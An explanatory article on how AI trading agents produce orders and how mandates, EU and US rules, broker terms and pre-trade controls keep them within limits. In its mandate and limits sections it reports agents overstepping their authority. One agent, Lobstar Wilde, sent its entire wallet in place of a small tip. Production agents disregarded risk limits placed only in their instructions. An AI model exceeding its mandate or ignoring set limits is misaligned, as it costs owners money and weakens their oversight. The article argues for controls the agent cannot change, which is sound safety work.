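# Safety and assurance of AI agents that trade and rebalance portfolios

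## How an AI trading agent turns information into orders

A trading agent is an AI system that chooses at least some trades itself and can send orders, directly or through other software. It may pick individual shares, quote prices to other traders, or rebalance a portfolio, which means buying and selling to return it to its target weights. Software has sent orders to financial markets for decades, and banks and fund managers have long used statistical models to guide it. In 2026, private individuals, whom the industry calls retail customers, also became able to connect a general-purpose AI model to a brokerage account and let it trade.

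An AI trading agent is safe when its trades stay within what the owner intended, what the owner can afford to lose and what market rules allow. Assurance is the evidence that they do, which comes from test results, limits, live monitoring and records. Both depend on which steps in producing an order the AI model handles, because a poor forecast and an unwanted sale need different checks.

### One order, from data to settlement

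A hypothetical fund has 100 million euros and a target of 60 percent in equities (shares in companies) and 40 percent in bonds (tradable loans to governments and companies). Equities then rise by 10 percent while bond prices stay the same.

An order starts with data. Rebalancing needs only current prices and a list of holdings, but other strategies also draw on news, company accounts and analysts' reports. A large language model (a model that learns from vast amounts of text and generates text) can convert such prose into numbers. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is an industry-led body for wholesale markets, where banks, funds and large companies deal with one another. Its *AI in Trading* (2026) gives the example of a currency dealer that feeds news and central bank data through language models to produce scores for market sentiment. Language models are slow by trading standards,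 so the dealer keeps them several steps away from clients and trading venues, and its staff can evaluate the scores as they would any other signal.

A signal is a number or judgement used to decide what to hold, such as a forecast of next month's return. In plain rebalancing, the only signal is how far the holdings have drifted from their target weights. Equities now make up 66 million of the fund's 106 million euros, or 62.3 percent.

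The agent then needs target weights. The fund in this example has fixed them at 60 and 40, but an AI model could propose them. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research systems, describes one named RAPTOR, in which language models supply views on assets, each with a degree of confidence. A conventional formula, the Black–Litterman model, takes in those views, and an optimiser applies the portfolio's constraints and produces the weights. Letting a language model set the weights unaided is riskier. *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites a working paper in which researchers asked AI models for a general investment strategy. The models recommended concentrated portfolios that leaned towards highly valued companies and those with the most media coverage.

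Order sizing is then arithmetic. For each asset:

order = target weight × current portfolio value − current holding

| Millions of euros | At the start | After the rise | Target | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | 60.0 | 66.0 | 63.6 | sell 2.4 |
| Bonds | 40.0 | 40.0 | 42.4 | buy 2.4 |
| Total | 100.0 | 106.0 | 106.0 | 0 |

The two orders cancel out because the targets and the holdings both add up to 106 million euros. An easy mistake is to sell 6 million of equities, which would return them to their old value of 60 million. That would leave them at 56.6 percent of the portfolio, further from the target than before the trade.

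Plain-language instructions can be ambiguous. Interactive Brokers, a large broker that opened its accounts to autonomous AI trading in October 2026, offers the sample instruction "Each morning, trim any position above 10% of my portfolio back to 8%." The broker confines the AI to a dedicated part of the client's account, so "my portfolio" could mean that part or everything the client owns. Suppose a client has 50,000 dollars in total, with 20,000 in the AI's part, including a 3,000 dollar holding in one company. The holding is 15 percent of the AI's part, so on the first reading the agent should sell 1,400 dollars of it. On the second reading, the holding is 6 percent of the portfolio and the agent should do nothing. Hua and colleagues cite work on this problem by Kang and colleagues, who examine how language models interpret incomplete instructions, request the missing details and write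 a standardised order.

Selling 2.4 million euros of equities at once could push the price down. Traders therefore split the whole order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders. Suppose the fund holds its equities through an exchange-traded fund, whose shares trade like those of a company, and each share is priced at 48 euros. The parent order is then 50,000 shares. A common method aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total value of the day's trades divided by the number of shares traded. To stay close to that average, the algorithm sells in proportion to expected market volume. If a forecast puts 12 percent of the day's volume in the first half hour, the algorithm sells 6,000 shares in that time. In FMSB's version of this example, AI models forecast price and volume, while ordinary code splits and schedules the order. An AI model can also do the scheduling.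 In PACE, a research system, a language model plans the parent order over a long horizon and adjusts the plan as prices move.

Each child order must then pass the pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks between the trading system and the market. A hard block stops an order, and neither the trader nor the agent can override it. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold, which a trader may deliberately override. Typical checks cover the order's size, how far its price is from the market price, and the position that would result. Firms also keep a kill switch that cancels open orders and prevents new ones, for one algorithm or for the whole firm. In addition to these software controls, the people in the independent risk function monitor trading. They do not report to the traders and have the power to challenge them.

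FMSB found that current wholesale systems keep these checks outside the AI layer, and its argument that existing controls can cope depends largely on that separation. FMSB acknowledges that putting an AI model inside the control layer would weaken the argument. Some research designs keep the same separation. AgenticAITA, another system in Hua and colleagues' survey, lets language models deliberate over a trade and then passes the result through a gate with fixed safety rules.

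An order that passes the controls goes to a trading venue, such as a stock exchange. Where several venues trade the same share, a smart order router picks among them, and an AI model can estimate which one is likely to fill the order at the best price. The fund may go through a broker or use direct electronic access, which lets a client send orders to a venue using a firm's membership there. Settlement, the exchange of securities for cash, usually follows one or two business days after the trade. If the bond purchase settles a day before the equity sale, the fund has to find 2.4 million euros for that day. AI has a minor role at this stage, mostly in reviewing trade documents. The completed trades then update the list of holdings, which is the starting point for the next decision.

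### Four kinds of system behind the order

Very different software can produce the same sale of 50,000 shares. The simplest is a fixed-rule algorithm, which might sell equities down to 60 percent of the portfolio whenever they exceed 62 percent. The same inputs always produce the same order, and a reviewer can read the rule. This kind of algorithm involves no AI, and many rebalancing programs need nothing more.

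A forecasting model learns from past data how inputs relate to an outcome, such as the next hour's trading volume. It outputs a number that other code uses. When the volume forecast in the example is wrong, the algorithm sells too many shares in the morning and too few in the afternoon, but the total remains 50,000. FMSB notes that staff can check a forecast against what happened even when nobody can explain how the model reached it. The model doesn't choose trades, so it is not a trading agent. FMSB found that the most common use of AI in trading is to supply inputs of this sort to other code.

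A reinforcement-learning trader learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When selling a block of shares, for example, it repeatedly observes the number of shares left, the time left and current prices, chooses how many shares to sell now, and receives a reward. Training searches for a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, that maximizes the expected total reward over the whole sale. The designers define the reward, which might be the proceeds of each trade less a penalty for shares still unsold at the close. If the reward omits something the owner cares about, training can produce a policy that the owner would have rejected.

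FMSB illustrates another weakness with a hypothetical case in which two bond dealers each run a reinforcement-learning agent that adjusts its quotes and order sizes based on its own results. If an agent's orders move the price and the agent treats that movement as new information, it trades faster and moves the price further.

A language-model agent combines a large language model with memory and tools, which are programs the model can call. The surrounding software gives the model the owner's instructions and a list of tools, and the model responds with a request, such as one for the account's current positions. The software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model requests an order or stops. Many brokers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside services. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI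 agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that agents that customers connected through MCP to Robinhood, a US retail broker, could read balances, positions and order history, and buy and sell shares.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) divides these agents into perception, memory, reasoning and execution components. Memory includes the text the model is currently given, an archive the agent can search by meaning, and structured stores of facts. Without the execution component, a language model that can read an account but has no tool for placing orders is only a research assistant. Some designs use several language models, with a strategy agent that proposes trades to earn returns and a risk agent that assesses them and argues for changing or rejecting them.

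According to FMSB, risk comes more from the scope and complexity of the task than from the AI technique. That is persuasive for a volume forecast, where a cruder statistical model could make the same error, but less so for language-model agents. FMSB wants validation to establish, at a minimum, that a model's outputs are reproducible under equivalent conditions, yet language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different orders. The model's supplier may also replace it with a new version. For the algorithm's owner, that can be a material change, meaning one that may alter the algorithm's behavior, risk or compliance and so calls for retesting.

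### How far adoption has gone

In wholesale markets, autonomous trading by AI had hardly begun by late 2026. FMSB's February review, which drew on discussions with practitioners from its member firms, found no fully autonomous market-facing AI and no known use of generative AI, which includes language models, in direct trading. The currency dealer's sentiment scores are consistent with this, since other models and controls stand between the scores and the market. The review may understate AI's use, because FMSB's members would bear the cost of any new rules for AI and trading firms outside the membership could be further along.

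The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, concluded in April that the system had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though it expected the risks to grow (CNA, *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*). At the Swiss bank UBS, agents can execute trades once a human adviser approves them (InvestmentNews, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*). St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported that in November traders still considered agentic trading a distant prospect, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

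Retail brokers moved much faster. Moomoo, a trading platform, introduced agentic trading in April, and its US chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that agents could execute about 20 percent of the platform's volume by the end of the year. Robinhood followed in May with a test version limited to shares. Its terms leave customers liable for the agent's trades. Semafor called Robinhood's version the first of its kind for retail investors, although Moomoo's service was already running.

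These early connections required some technical skill. At the end of September, Robinhood removed that requirement by giving all of its roughly 29 million customers access to built-in agents. Customers can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic and write instructions in plain English. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes "Loops", standing instructions under which an agent can check the market each morning or run a strategy overnight. Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time, and the agent needs approval before each transaction only if they require it. Until October, Interactive Brokers clients reviewed each AI-written order before submitting it. The company then began to let eligible clients waive the review.

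The availability of trading agents is a poor guide to how much people use them. Robinhood says that customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts before the September launch, about half a percent of its customer base. It also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. If they all came from those 150,000 accounts, each account would average about 200 a day, which suggests that the count includes data requests as well as trades. Moomoo's 20 percent is an executive's forecast.

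Some people build their own agents. In the CNA commentary, a researcher who studies rivers and glaciers and had never traded describes how he built one in six days with an AI coding tool. His system uses a language model to trade around the clock on prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome of events.

Research on these agents is more advanced than their live use, and most of the evidence comes from simulation. Hua and colleagues found that agents are concentrated at the signal stage and that few systems connect signals to portfolio construction, execution and risk control. Most tests of order execution were dry runs, replays of historical data or backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have performed on past data. A backtest typically yields a return and a drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its highest point to a later low. Both depend on what the simulation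 leaves out. Of the 185 studies that Xia and colleagues collected, 80 had an agent produce trades and measured the results in a simulated or live market. Only 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs. At an assumed cost of 0.05 percent of the amount traded, the fund's two trades, which total 4.8 million euros, cost 2,400 euros. An agent that traded as much on each of 250 days would spend 600,000 euros a year, nearly 0.6 percent of the portfolio, and a backtest without costs would overstate its profit by that amount.

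## Deciding what the agent may do and who answers for its trades

Before a trading agent goes live, its owner has to decide what it may do with the account. The mandate records that decision in writing. A strategy gives the agent a goal, such as keeping 60 percent of a fund in equities, and the mandate sets what it may do to reach that goal. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Greg Ruppert, an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, lists the risk that AI agents may exceed the authority their user gave them or meant to give them. If the owner never wrote that authority down, it will be hard to show that the agent exceeded it.

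### Writing a mandate

For the fund in the earlier example, which had grown to 106 million euros, a mandate might contain these terms:

| Term | Example for the fund |
|---|---|
| Instruments | Two exchange-traded funds, one of equities and one of bonds; no derivatives |
| Capital | This portfolio only |
| Leverage | None, except up to 3 million euros for two business days while a sale settles |
| Turnover | At most 20 million euros of purchases and sales a year |
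| Venues | Two named stock exchanges, through the fund's broker |
| Hours | 10:00 to 17:00 on trading days, when staff are at their desks |
| Withdrawals | None; cash leaves the account only to pay for purchases |
| Human approval | Any order above 5 million euros and any change to the target weights |

The leverage exception covers the day when the bond purchase has settled but the equity sale has not, because a flat ban on borrowing would block an ordinary rebalancing. The turnover limit leaves room for four rebalancings of 4.8 million euros each. An agent that traded that much every day would reach the limit on its fifth day. By then, its trades would have cost the fund less than 10,000 euros, at the assumed rate of 0.05 percent.

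With leverage, a customer can lose more than they deposit, even when the agent has an account of its own. Suppose a customer puts 20,000 dollars into the account and the agent borrows another 20,000 to buy shares. If the shares fall by 60 percent, the loss is 24,000 dollars, which uses up the deposit and leaves the customer owing 4,000.

Letting an agent withdraw money calls for more caution than letting it trade, because a mistaken transfer can leave the owner with nothing, while a mistaken purchase usually leaves an asset with some value. An agent that logs in with its owner's password can do everything the owner can, including moving money. Pan (2026), in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*, reports that the US broker Charles Schwab blocks outside agents that log in this way. Schwab plans to offer them a connection through the Model Context Protocol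 instead, which could let agents read balances and research but not move money.

A mandate also needs a named owner, a record of who may change it and an expiry date. Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, describes a "know your agent" framework proposed in a paper on AI agents in payments, which an official of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority co-wrote. Under this framework, a firm dealing with an agent would ask whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how its owner documented that authority, what records exist of its actions and who is liable.

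### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an OpenAI employee built an AI trading agent called Lobstar Wilde, gave it 50,000 dollars and instructed it to "make no mistakes". On 22 February, within three days of going live, the agent tried to send a stranger on X a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent everything it held. The agent put the amount at about a quarter of a million dollars, and the personal-finance site Finder, which describes the incident, gives no other basis for the figure.

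The mandate failed because it gave the agent control of the whole wallet for a task that needed a few dollars, and evidently nothing outside the model stopped a transfer of that size. Instructing the agent to make no mistakes did not reduce the possible loss. If the agent had paid tips from a separate wallet holding 200 dollars, the same error would have cost 200 dollars.

Finder describes the case as an AI system misreading a plain-language instruction, but the facts it gives show only that the amount was wrong. A confusion of units or a misread balance could also have caused the error. A separate wallet would have contained the loss in any of these cases.

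Finder also argues that the usual advice to retail customers, such as using a dedicated account, setting spending limits and requiring manual approval, would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde, because the agent was not a customer of any trading platform and the error took seconds. The speed of the error is a good argument against relying on someone to watch the account, but not against a transfer limit or an approval step, since both take effect before the money leaves.

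If both dollar figures are right, the agent's holdings had grown fivefold since the owner funded its wallet, and so had the possible loss. A mandate can limit that loss by requiring the owner to move gains out of the agent's reach once the balance passes a set amount.

### Four levels of authority

An owner can allow an agent to inform, to propose trades, to trade within limits or to change its own strategy.

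If an agent is only allowed to inform, it tells the fund's manager that equities have reached 62.3 percent of the portfolio, and the manager decides whether to trade and works out the order. The agent's errors cost nothing until a person acts on them, but the manager still does most of the work, and no trades happen while the manager is away.

An agent that only proposes trades might calculate a sale of 2.4 million euros, then wait for a person to approve it. This works well for rebalancing, where a delay of a few hours seldom matters and a person can check the arithmetic in a minute, but it works badly for fast strategies. The law firm Debevoise warns in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) that people will find it difficult to review AI recommendations in the time when a trade is most valuable. A large volume of orders is also a problem. Reviewing 200 orders at one minute each takes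 more than three hours, and a hurried approver may check very little.

An agent that trades within limits can send any order that fits its mandate, even overnight, and its owner can work out beforehand how much damage the limits allow. But agents with the same limits may have very different amounts of discretion. Anderson (2026), in *AI, Cybersecurity And Digital Assets*, contrasts telling a system to buy a set quantity at a set price with telling it to develop and execute a strategy from overnight news. The price-triggered purchase may be just a familiar order with an easier interface. Delegating the strategy also delegates investment judgement, which Anderson expects to raise harder questions about supervision and about the duties brokers and advisers owe their clients.

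An agent that changes its own strategy might lower the fund's equity target from 60 percent to 50 and sell another 10.6 million euros' worth of equities. It can respond to a market change before its owner notices it. But the owner can learn little about the new strategy from tests of the old one, and so loses much of the evidence that justified letting the agent trade.

The example mandate mixes these levels. The agent places routine orders on its own, but a person must approve large orders and new target weights. There is little reason to give the agent more autonomy for plain rebalancing, since the strategy rarely needs to change and the people who set it can change it themselves.

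### Responsibility under EU law

The EU's main law on investment markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that these parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it once it is in the market. The algorithm needs to determine only one of them. Software that only routes orders to a venue or processes trades afterwards falls outside the definition.

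ESMA's list of covered activities includes automated rebalancing decisions, whether they follow preset rules or respond to the market. A program that sells equities whenever they exceed 62 percent of the portfolio is therefore covered, even though it contains no AI.

An order still counts as algorithmic trading if a trader authorises it before it goes out because, according to ESMA, the algorithm has still determined part of the order. An agent that only points out an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. If the fund's manager alone decides on the sale but then hands the 50,000 shares to a VWAP algorithm, the trade is algorithmic.

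ESMA (2026) issued the briefing on 26 February as a nonbinding tool for national supervisors. A firm could contest this reading because it leaves the words "limited or no human intervention" with little effect, but it would be arguing against supervisors whom ESMA encourages to apply the briefing in authorisations and inspections.

A regulated firm remains responsible for its trading software even when it buys or outsources it. Suppose a Dutch investment firm rents a trading agent from a California software company that has no EU authorisation. According to ESMA, the Dutch firm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with MiFID II and with RTS 6, the EU's detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm. The firm can contract out work such as testing and record-keeping to the vendor, but not the regulatory responsibility. It must understand and oversee how the algorithm works,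 have access to data and test documents, and be able to suspend trading without the vendor's consent. These requirements are hard to meet for an agent built on a language model, because the vendor may itself rent the model from another company and know little about how that company tested it.

When one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaging in algorithmic trading too. If both firms trade by algorithm, both have to meet the rules. But if only one of them is an investment firm under MiFID II, that firm is responsible.

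Firms that provide direct electronic access also answer for what their clients do. A client that is an authorised investment firm is directly responsible for its own algorithms, but the provider must still ensure that the client complies. If the client is not an investment firm under MiFID II, the provider alone is responsible. Before granting access, the provider must check that the client can meet the requirements. It must then apply its own pre-trade controls to every order, separate from any the client has, and only the provider may set or alter them. A client's trading agent therefore cannot relax the provider's limits, even with its owner's permission.

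These rules leave a regulated firm little room for an agent that changes its own strategy. ESMA expects firms to approve and record every material change and to retest the algorithm afterwards. An agent that rewrote its strategy would satisfy this only if the firm tested and approved the new version before the agent traded on it. Splitting the change into small steps would not help, because ESMA also wants firms to guard against minor recalibrations that add up to a material change.

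### What retail brokers' terms leave to the customer

Retail platforms in the United States assign responsibility mainly by contract. Finder compared the disclosures of five of them in August 2026 and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

| Platform | Terms on a mistaken trade, as Finder reports them | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades | Dedicated account; a notification for each trade; customer can disconnect the agent |
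| Public | Customer judges whether a strategy is suitable and verifies instructions | Customer approves each agent before it goes live |
| SoFi (through Composer) | Customer makes the ultimate decision on every trade | Customer sets the rules beforehand and can backtest them |
| Coinbase for Agents | Customer takes full responsibility for trading | Isolated sub-account; limits on capital, assets and trade size |
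| Webull | Customer verifies orders and monitors positions; Webull accepts no liability for AI-directed losses | No separate account described; the agent connects to the main one |

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs when they use an agent to place orders. The agent can trade only in a dedicated account, but it can read the positions, transactions and account numbers in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. The dedicated account therefore limits how much the agent can lose but does little to protect the customer's privacy.

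Because there is so little difference in who bears the loss, the account's structure matters more to a customer than the wording on liability. The client described earlier has $50,000 in total, with $20,000 in the part of the account open to the AI. If a faulty agent can't borrow or trade derivatives, the most it can lose there is $20,000, compared with $50,000 if it were connected to a main account holding all the client's money.

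Brokers also differ in their approval settings. Robinhood turns trade approvals on by default, according to its *Put institutional power to work*, so customers have to switch them off before an agent can trade alone. Interactive Brokers required clients to review every order until October, when it dropped that blanket requirement.

Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing a pre-release version of the company's own agent, disabling the agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received. The agreement also holds the user responsible for manipulative trading patterns the agent produces, even unintended ones. Customers' terms may differ, but an owner should find out how to cancel open orders before letting an agent place any.

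Investor-protection insurance does not cover losses from an agent's trading mistakes. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to 500,000 dollars per customer, including up to 250,000 in cash, when a US brokerage firm fails and customers' assets are missing. According to Finder, it does not cover a fall in an investment's value or claims over bad advice. If an agent misreads an instruction and loses 5,000 dollars in an account at a solvent broker, SIPC pays nothing. Cryptocurrency held through Robinhood's crypto company has no SIPC protection even if that company fails.

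Finder reports that, by Robinhood's count, about 200,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion. That averages roughly $8,000 of trades per account, so most of these customers have probably risked modest sums so far.

### US regulators and the dispute over brokers' duties

In discussing Robinhood's disclosures, LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that a contract can determine whether the broker or the customer bears a loss, but not what the law requires of either.

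FINRA holds that its existing rules apply to AI. It added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report in December 2025, and Ruppert followed in January with a post listing the agents that brokers were beginning to explore, including agents that devise strategies and execute trades. He noted that the post created no new requirements. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, repeated in October that AI does not change firms' supervisory obligations, and added that firms need people who are accountable for the results (IT Brew, *How FINRA is using AI*). The law firm Snell & Wilmer, in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), argues that a firm's obligations shift materially once its AI can act as well as write. The two views are compatible, because the duty to supervise stays the same even though supervising software that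 places orders involves more than checking what it writes.

FINRA's statements focus on AI that brokers use and offer much less guidance on agents that customers bring. US brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, so Robinhood's statement that it does not recommend these agents matters legally. The company behind the agent might also owe duties. Debevoise explains that US law defines a broker as someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others, and an investment adviser as someone paid to give advice on securities. A developer whose tool places trades or gives investment advice could fall under either definition and have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

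The SEC has offered little guidance on this. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, its chairman, Atkins (2026), acknowledged that software does not always fit the categories in existing rules, though he was speaking of trading on blockchains. In October, the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance from regulators because it might come too late (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). Days later, the SEC said it would try to guard against cyberattacks by scrutinising financial firms' use of AI (Corso, 2026, *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*).

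In a letter of 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC 13 questions, including whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties and when an agent's developer must register. They asked for answers by 31 July, but Finder knew of no public reply by late August.

The letter also sets out the consumer-protection objection. People who trade through a registered broker expect certain protections, yet the broker disclaims any control over the agent and does not audit it. The agent may know nothing of the customer's finances or risk tolerance. A financial adviser quoted in The Daily Upside's *Robinhood’s New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors* adds that Robinhood makes money by executing trades, so it gains when agents trade more. Carolan sees the same conflict of interest at any firm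 that charges per transaction. He also asks whether a broker implies approval of a particular agent by supporting it.

Robinhood's disclosures and product pages present the customer as being in control. The customer picks the agent, decides how much money to put in the separate account and can review each trade. Choosing the deposit does limit the possible loss, provided that the account carries no leverage. The case for customer control is weaker on supervision, because Robinhood makes customers responsible for monitoring their agents but warns in the same disclosure that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". A customer who turns approvals off so that the agent can trade overnight is unlikely to be watching it.

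The reply is also harder to defend for the agents that Robinhood now builds into its own app. Robinhood says in the employee agreement that another company's language model generates the output, but that Robinhood provides the tools, skills and interface and connects them to its trading systems. A broker that assembles an agent this way can control what the agent is able to do, even if it cannot predict what the model will write.

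## Setting order and exposure limits the agent cannot change

If a fund's written mandate requires approval for any order above 5 million euros, something has to enforce that limit by checking each order before it reaches the market. The owner can put the limit in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them, or put it in separate code that every order must pass through.

### Why limits belong outside the model

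A limit in a language model's instructions is text like any other, and it may have little effect on what the model does. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, tracked two fleets of agents that their own company runs. In the first, 3,505 customer accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. In the second, several hundred agents traded perpetual futures, which are leveraged contracts with no expiry date, mostly with simulated money at live prices. An exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, such a position when losses have used up most of the money behind it.

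The company instructed the agents to calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did so in 45 percent of opening trades, and chose the same position sizes as when they did not. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the rest. The researchers think the agents tended to state the distance when a trade was already aggressive, so the calculation probably did no harm, but it did not restrain the agents either. Median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets.

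A setting that looks like a limit may not be one. Both fleets gave users a slider for how often the agent should trade. In the first fleet, agents mostly followed the slider even when a user's written strategy called for more trading, but in the second, they routinely followed the written strategy instead. An owner therefore needs to know whether code enforces a setting or the software only passes it to the model.

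A mechanical rule that attached a stop-loss at 2 percent and a profit target at 4 percent to each opening order worked better. It improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, and about 60 percent of the gain came from avoiding large losses on positions that had ended in liquidation. None of the exit rules tested made the fleet profitable. A quota error also left 24 of 35 new positions without a stop during one 48-hour period. A safer design would reject the opening order whenever it could not place the stop.

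*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), the same group's earlier paper on the first fleet, concludes that reliability depends on the whole system around the model. Xia and colleagues also want safety checks outside the model's reasoning, but found that research papers seldom describe such checks in enough detail to reproduce them.

The checks on order and exposure limits should run on a system the agent cannot log in to, such as the broker's. An agent with access to the computer that stores the limits could rewrite them, even if the code that enforces them is separate from the agent's.

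### The five EU pre-trade controls

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have five controls:

- A price collar rejects an order whose price is too far from a reference, such as the last trade.
- A maximum order value limits price multiplied by quantity.
- A maximum order volume limits the number of shares or other units.
- A message limit caps how many new orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends to a venue in a given time.
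- A throttle on repeated execution counts how often a strategy has run and disables it after a set number, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

ESMA expects firms to apply all five to every instrument they trade by algorithm. A firm that leaves one out has to justify the omission in its annual self-assessment, and it cannot rely solely on the trading venue's checks.

Suppose the fund's equity holding trades at 50 euros a share. The agent tries to sell 2.4 million euros' worth, or 48,000 shares, but enters 2.4 million as the number of shares. The resulting order is for 120 million euros, more than the whole fund is worth. The order passes the price collar because its price is correct, but a maximum order value of 10 million euros stops it.

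At 50 euros a share, a maximum order volume of 200,000 shares is equivalent to a maximum order value of 10 million euros. It is worth having both limits because the value check needs a price, while the volume check still works if the price feed fails.

In a second case, the agent enters the parent order correctly and an algorithm splits it into child orders of 0.2 million euros. Twelve of them complete the sale. A fault then keeps the algorithm in a loop, and it tries to send 40, for a total of 8 million. Each is within the child limit of 0.25 million, and even the total is below the 10 million limit on a single order. A cumulative check compares the running total with the parent order:

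12 × 0.2 million = 2.4 million, which is allowed

13 × 0.2 million = 2.6 million, which is not

The check blocks the thirteenth order and prevents 5.6 million euros of unwanted sales.

| Control | Fund's setting | Order for 2.4 million shares | Loop of 40 child orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 3 percent of last price | Passes | Passes |
| Maximum order value | 10 million euros per parent, 0.25 million per child | Stopped | Passes |
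| Maximum order volume | 200,000 shares per parent, 5,000 per child | Stopped | Passes |
| Message limit | 100 a minute | Passes | Passes |
| Repeated execution | Two rebalancings a day | Passes | Passes, as one rebalancing |
| Cumulative check | Size of the parent order | Passes | Stopped after 12 |

The cumulative check does not catch the mistaken 120 million order, because the parent order itself is wrong. Checking only the child orders would also miss it, since an algorithm could split the 120 million into 600 orders of 0.2 million that each pass. ESMA therefore expects value or volume limits on both the parent and the child orders, as well as the cumulative check.

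The running total has to include orders as soon as the firm sends them. If it counted only completed trades, and three of the first twelve orders were still waiting for a buyer, the total would be only 1.8 million and three more orders could go through.

### Limits on exposure, leverage, losses and turnover

Some errors appear only at the portfolio level. If confirmation of a parent order goes missing, the agent may send a second parent order for the same 2.4 million euros, and the cumulative check starts again from zero. Article 15 also requires a firm to block orders that would compromise its own risk thresholds, which can apply to an instrument, a client, a trading desk or the whole firm.

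An exposure limit restricts the position that would result from a trade. If equities must stay between 55 and 65 percent of the fund's 106 million euros, the faulty loop could sell 7.6 million in 38 orders before the limit blocked the next one. This limit would be a poor substitute for the cumulative check. It would also miss the duplicated order, which would leave equities at 57.7 percent. A daily turnover limit of 6 million would catch the duplicate, because the intended sale and bond purchase already use 4.8 million.

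A leverage limit has to count the borrowing that open orders would create, and it can fail if another control stops only half of a trade. Citigroup's London securities firm had this problem in May 2018, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The firm had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's position. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its 20 million euro limit. Staff split the purchase and got 2 million shares into the closing auction, but did not notice the rejected sale until afterwards. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost 2.7 million dollars. If a control blocked the fund's equity sale but let its bond purchase through, the fund would owe 2.4 million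 euros, so its system should release the two orders together or hold both.

Loss limits can apply to one position or the whole portfolio. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market agent that has five hard limits set in code outside the prompt: a cap on each trade, a cap on total exposure, a cap on all contracts tied to the same event, a stop-loss on each position, and a halt to new positions after a large drawdown. The event cap prevents ten small bets on one election from adding up to a large bet.

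A drawdown halt is less suitable for rebalancing. Suppose the fund has just returned to its target weights, with 63.6 million euros in equities and 42.4 million in bonds, and has set the halt at 5 percent. If equities then fall by 10 percent, the fund is worth 99.6 million, 6 percent below its peak of 106 million. The halt would block the purchase of 2.5 million euros of equities needed to restore the target weights, even though nothing has malfunctioned. For this fund, it would make more sense to alert a person at 5 percent and reserve the automatic halt for a much larger fall.

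### The US Market Access Rule

The US SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, or give customers access to one. They must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders that exceed suitable price or size limits, either singly or over a short period. Finally, they must keep unauthorised people off the system and block trades in securities that a customer may not trade.

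The EU standard names specific controls, while the US rule mostly sets out what a broker's controls must achieve. For example, a US broker could meet the requirement on duplicate orders with something like the EU's throttle. The broker would have to set the throttle carefully, because an execution algorithm may legitimately send a dozen identical child orders.

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The main exception lets a broker allocate certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, against Knight Capital, whose faulty software had flooded the market with unintended orders in 2012. Under this rule, as under the EU's rules on direct electronic access, a customer's trading agent cannot relax the broker's limits.

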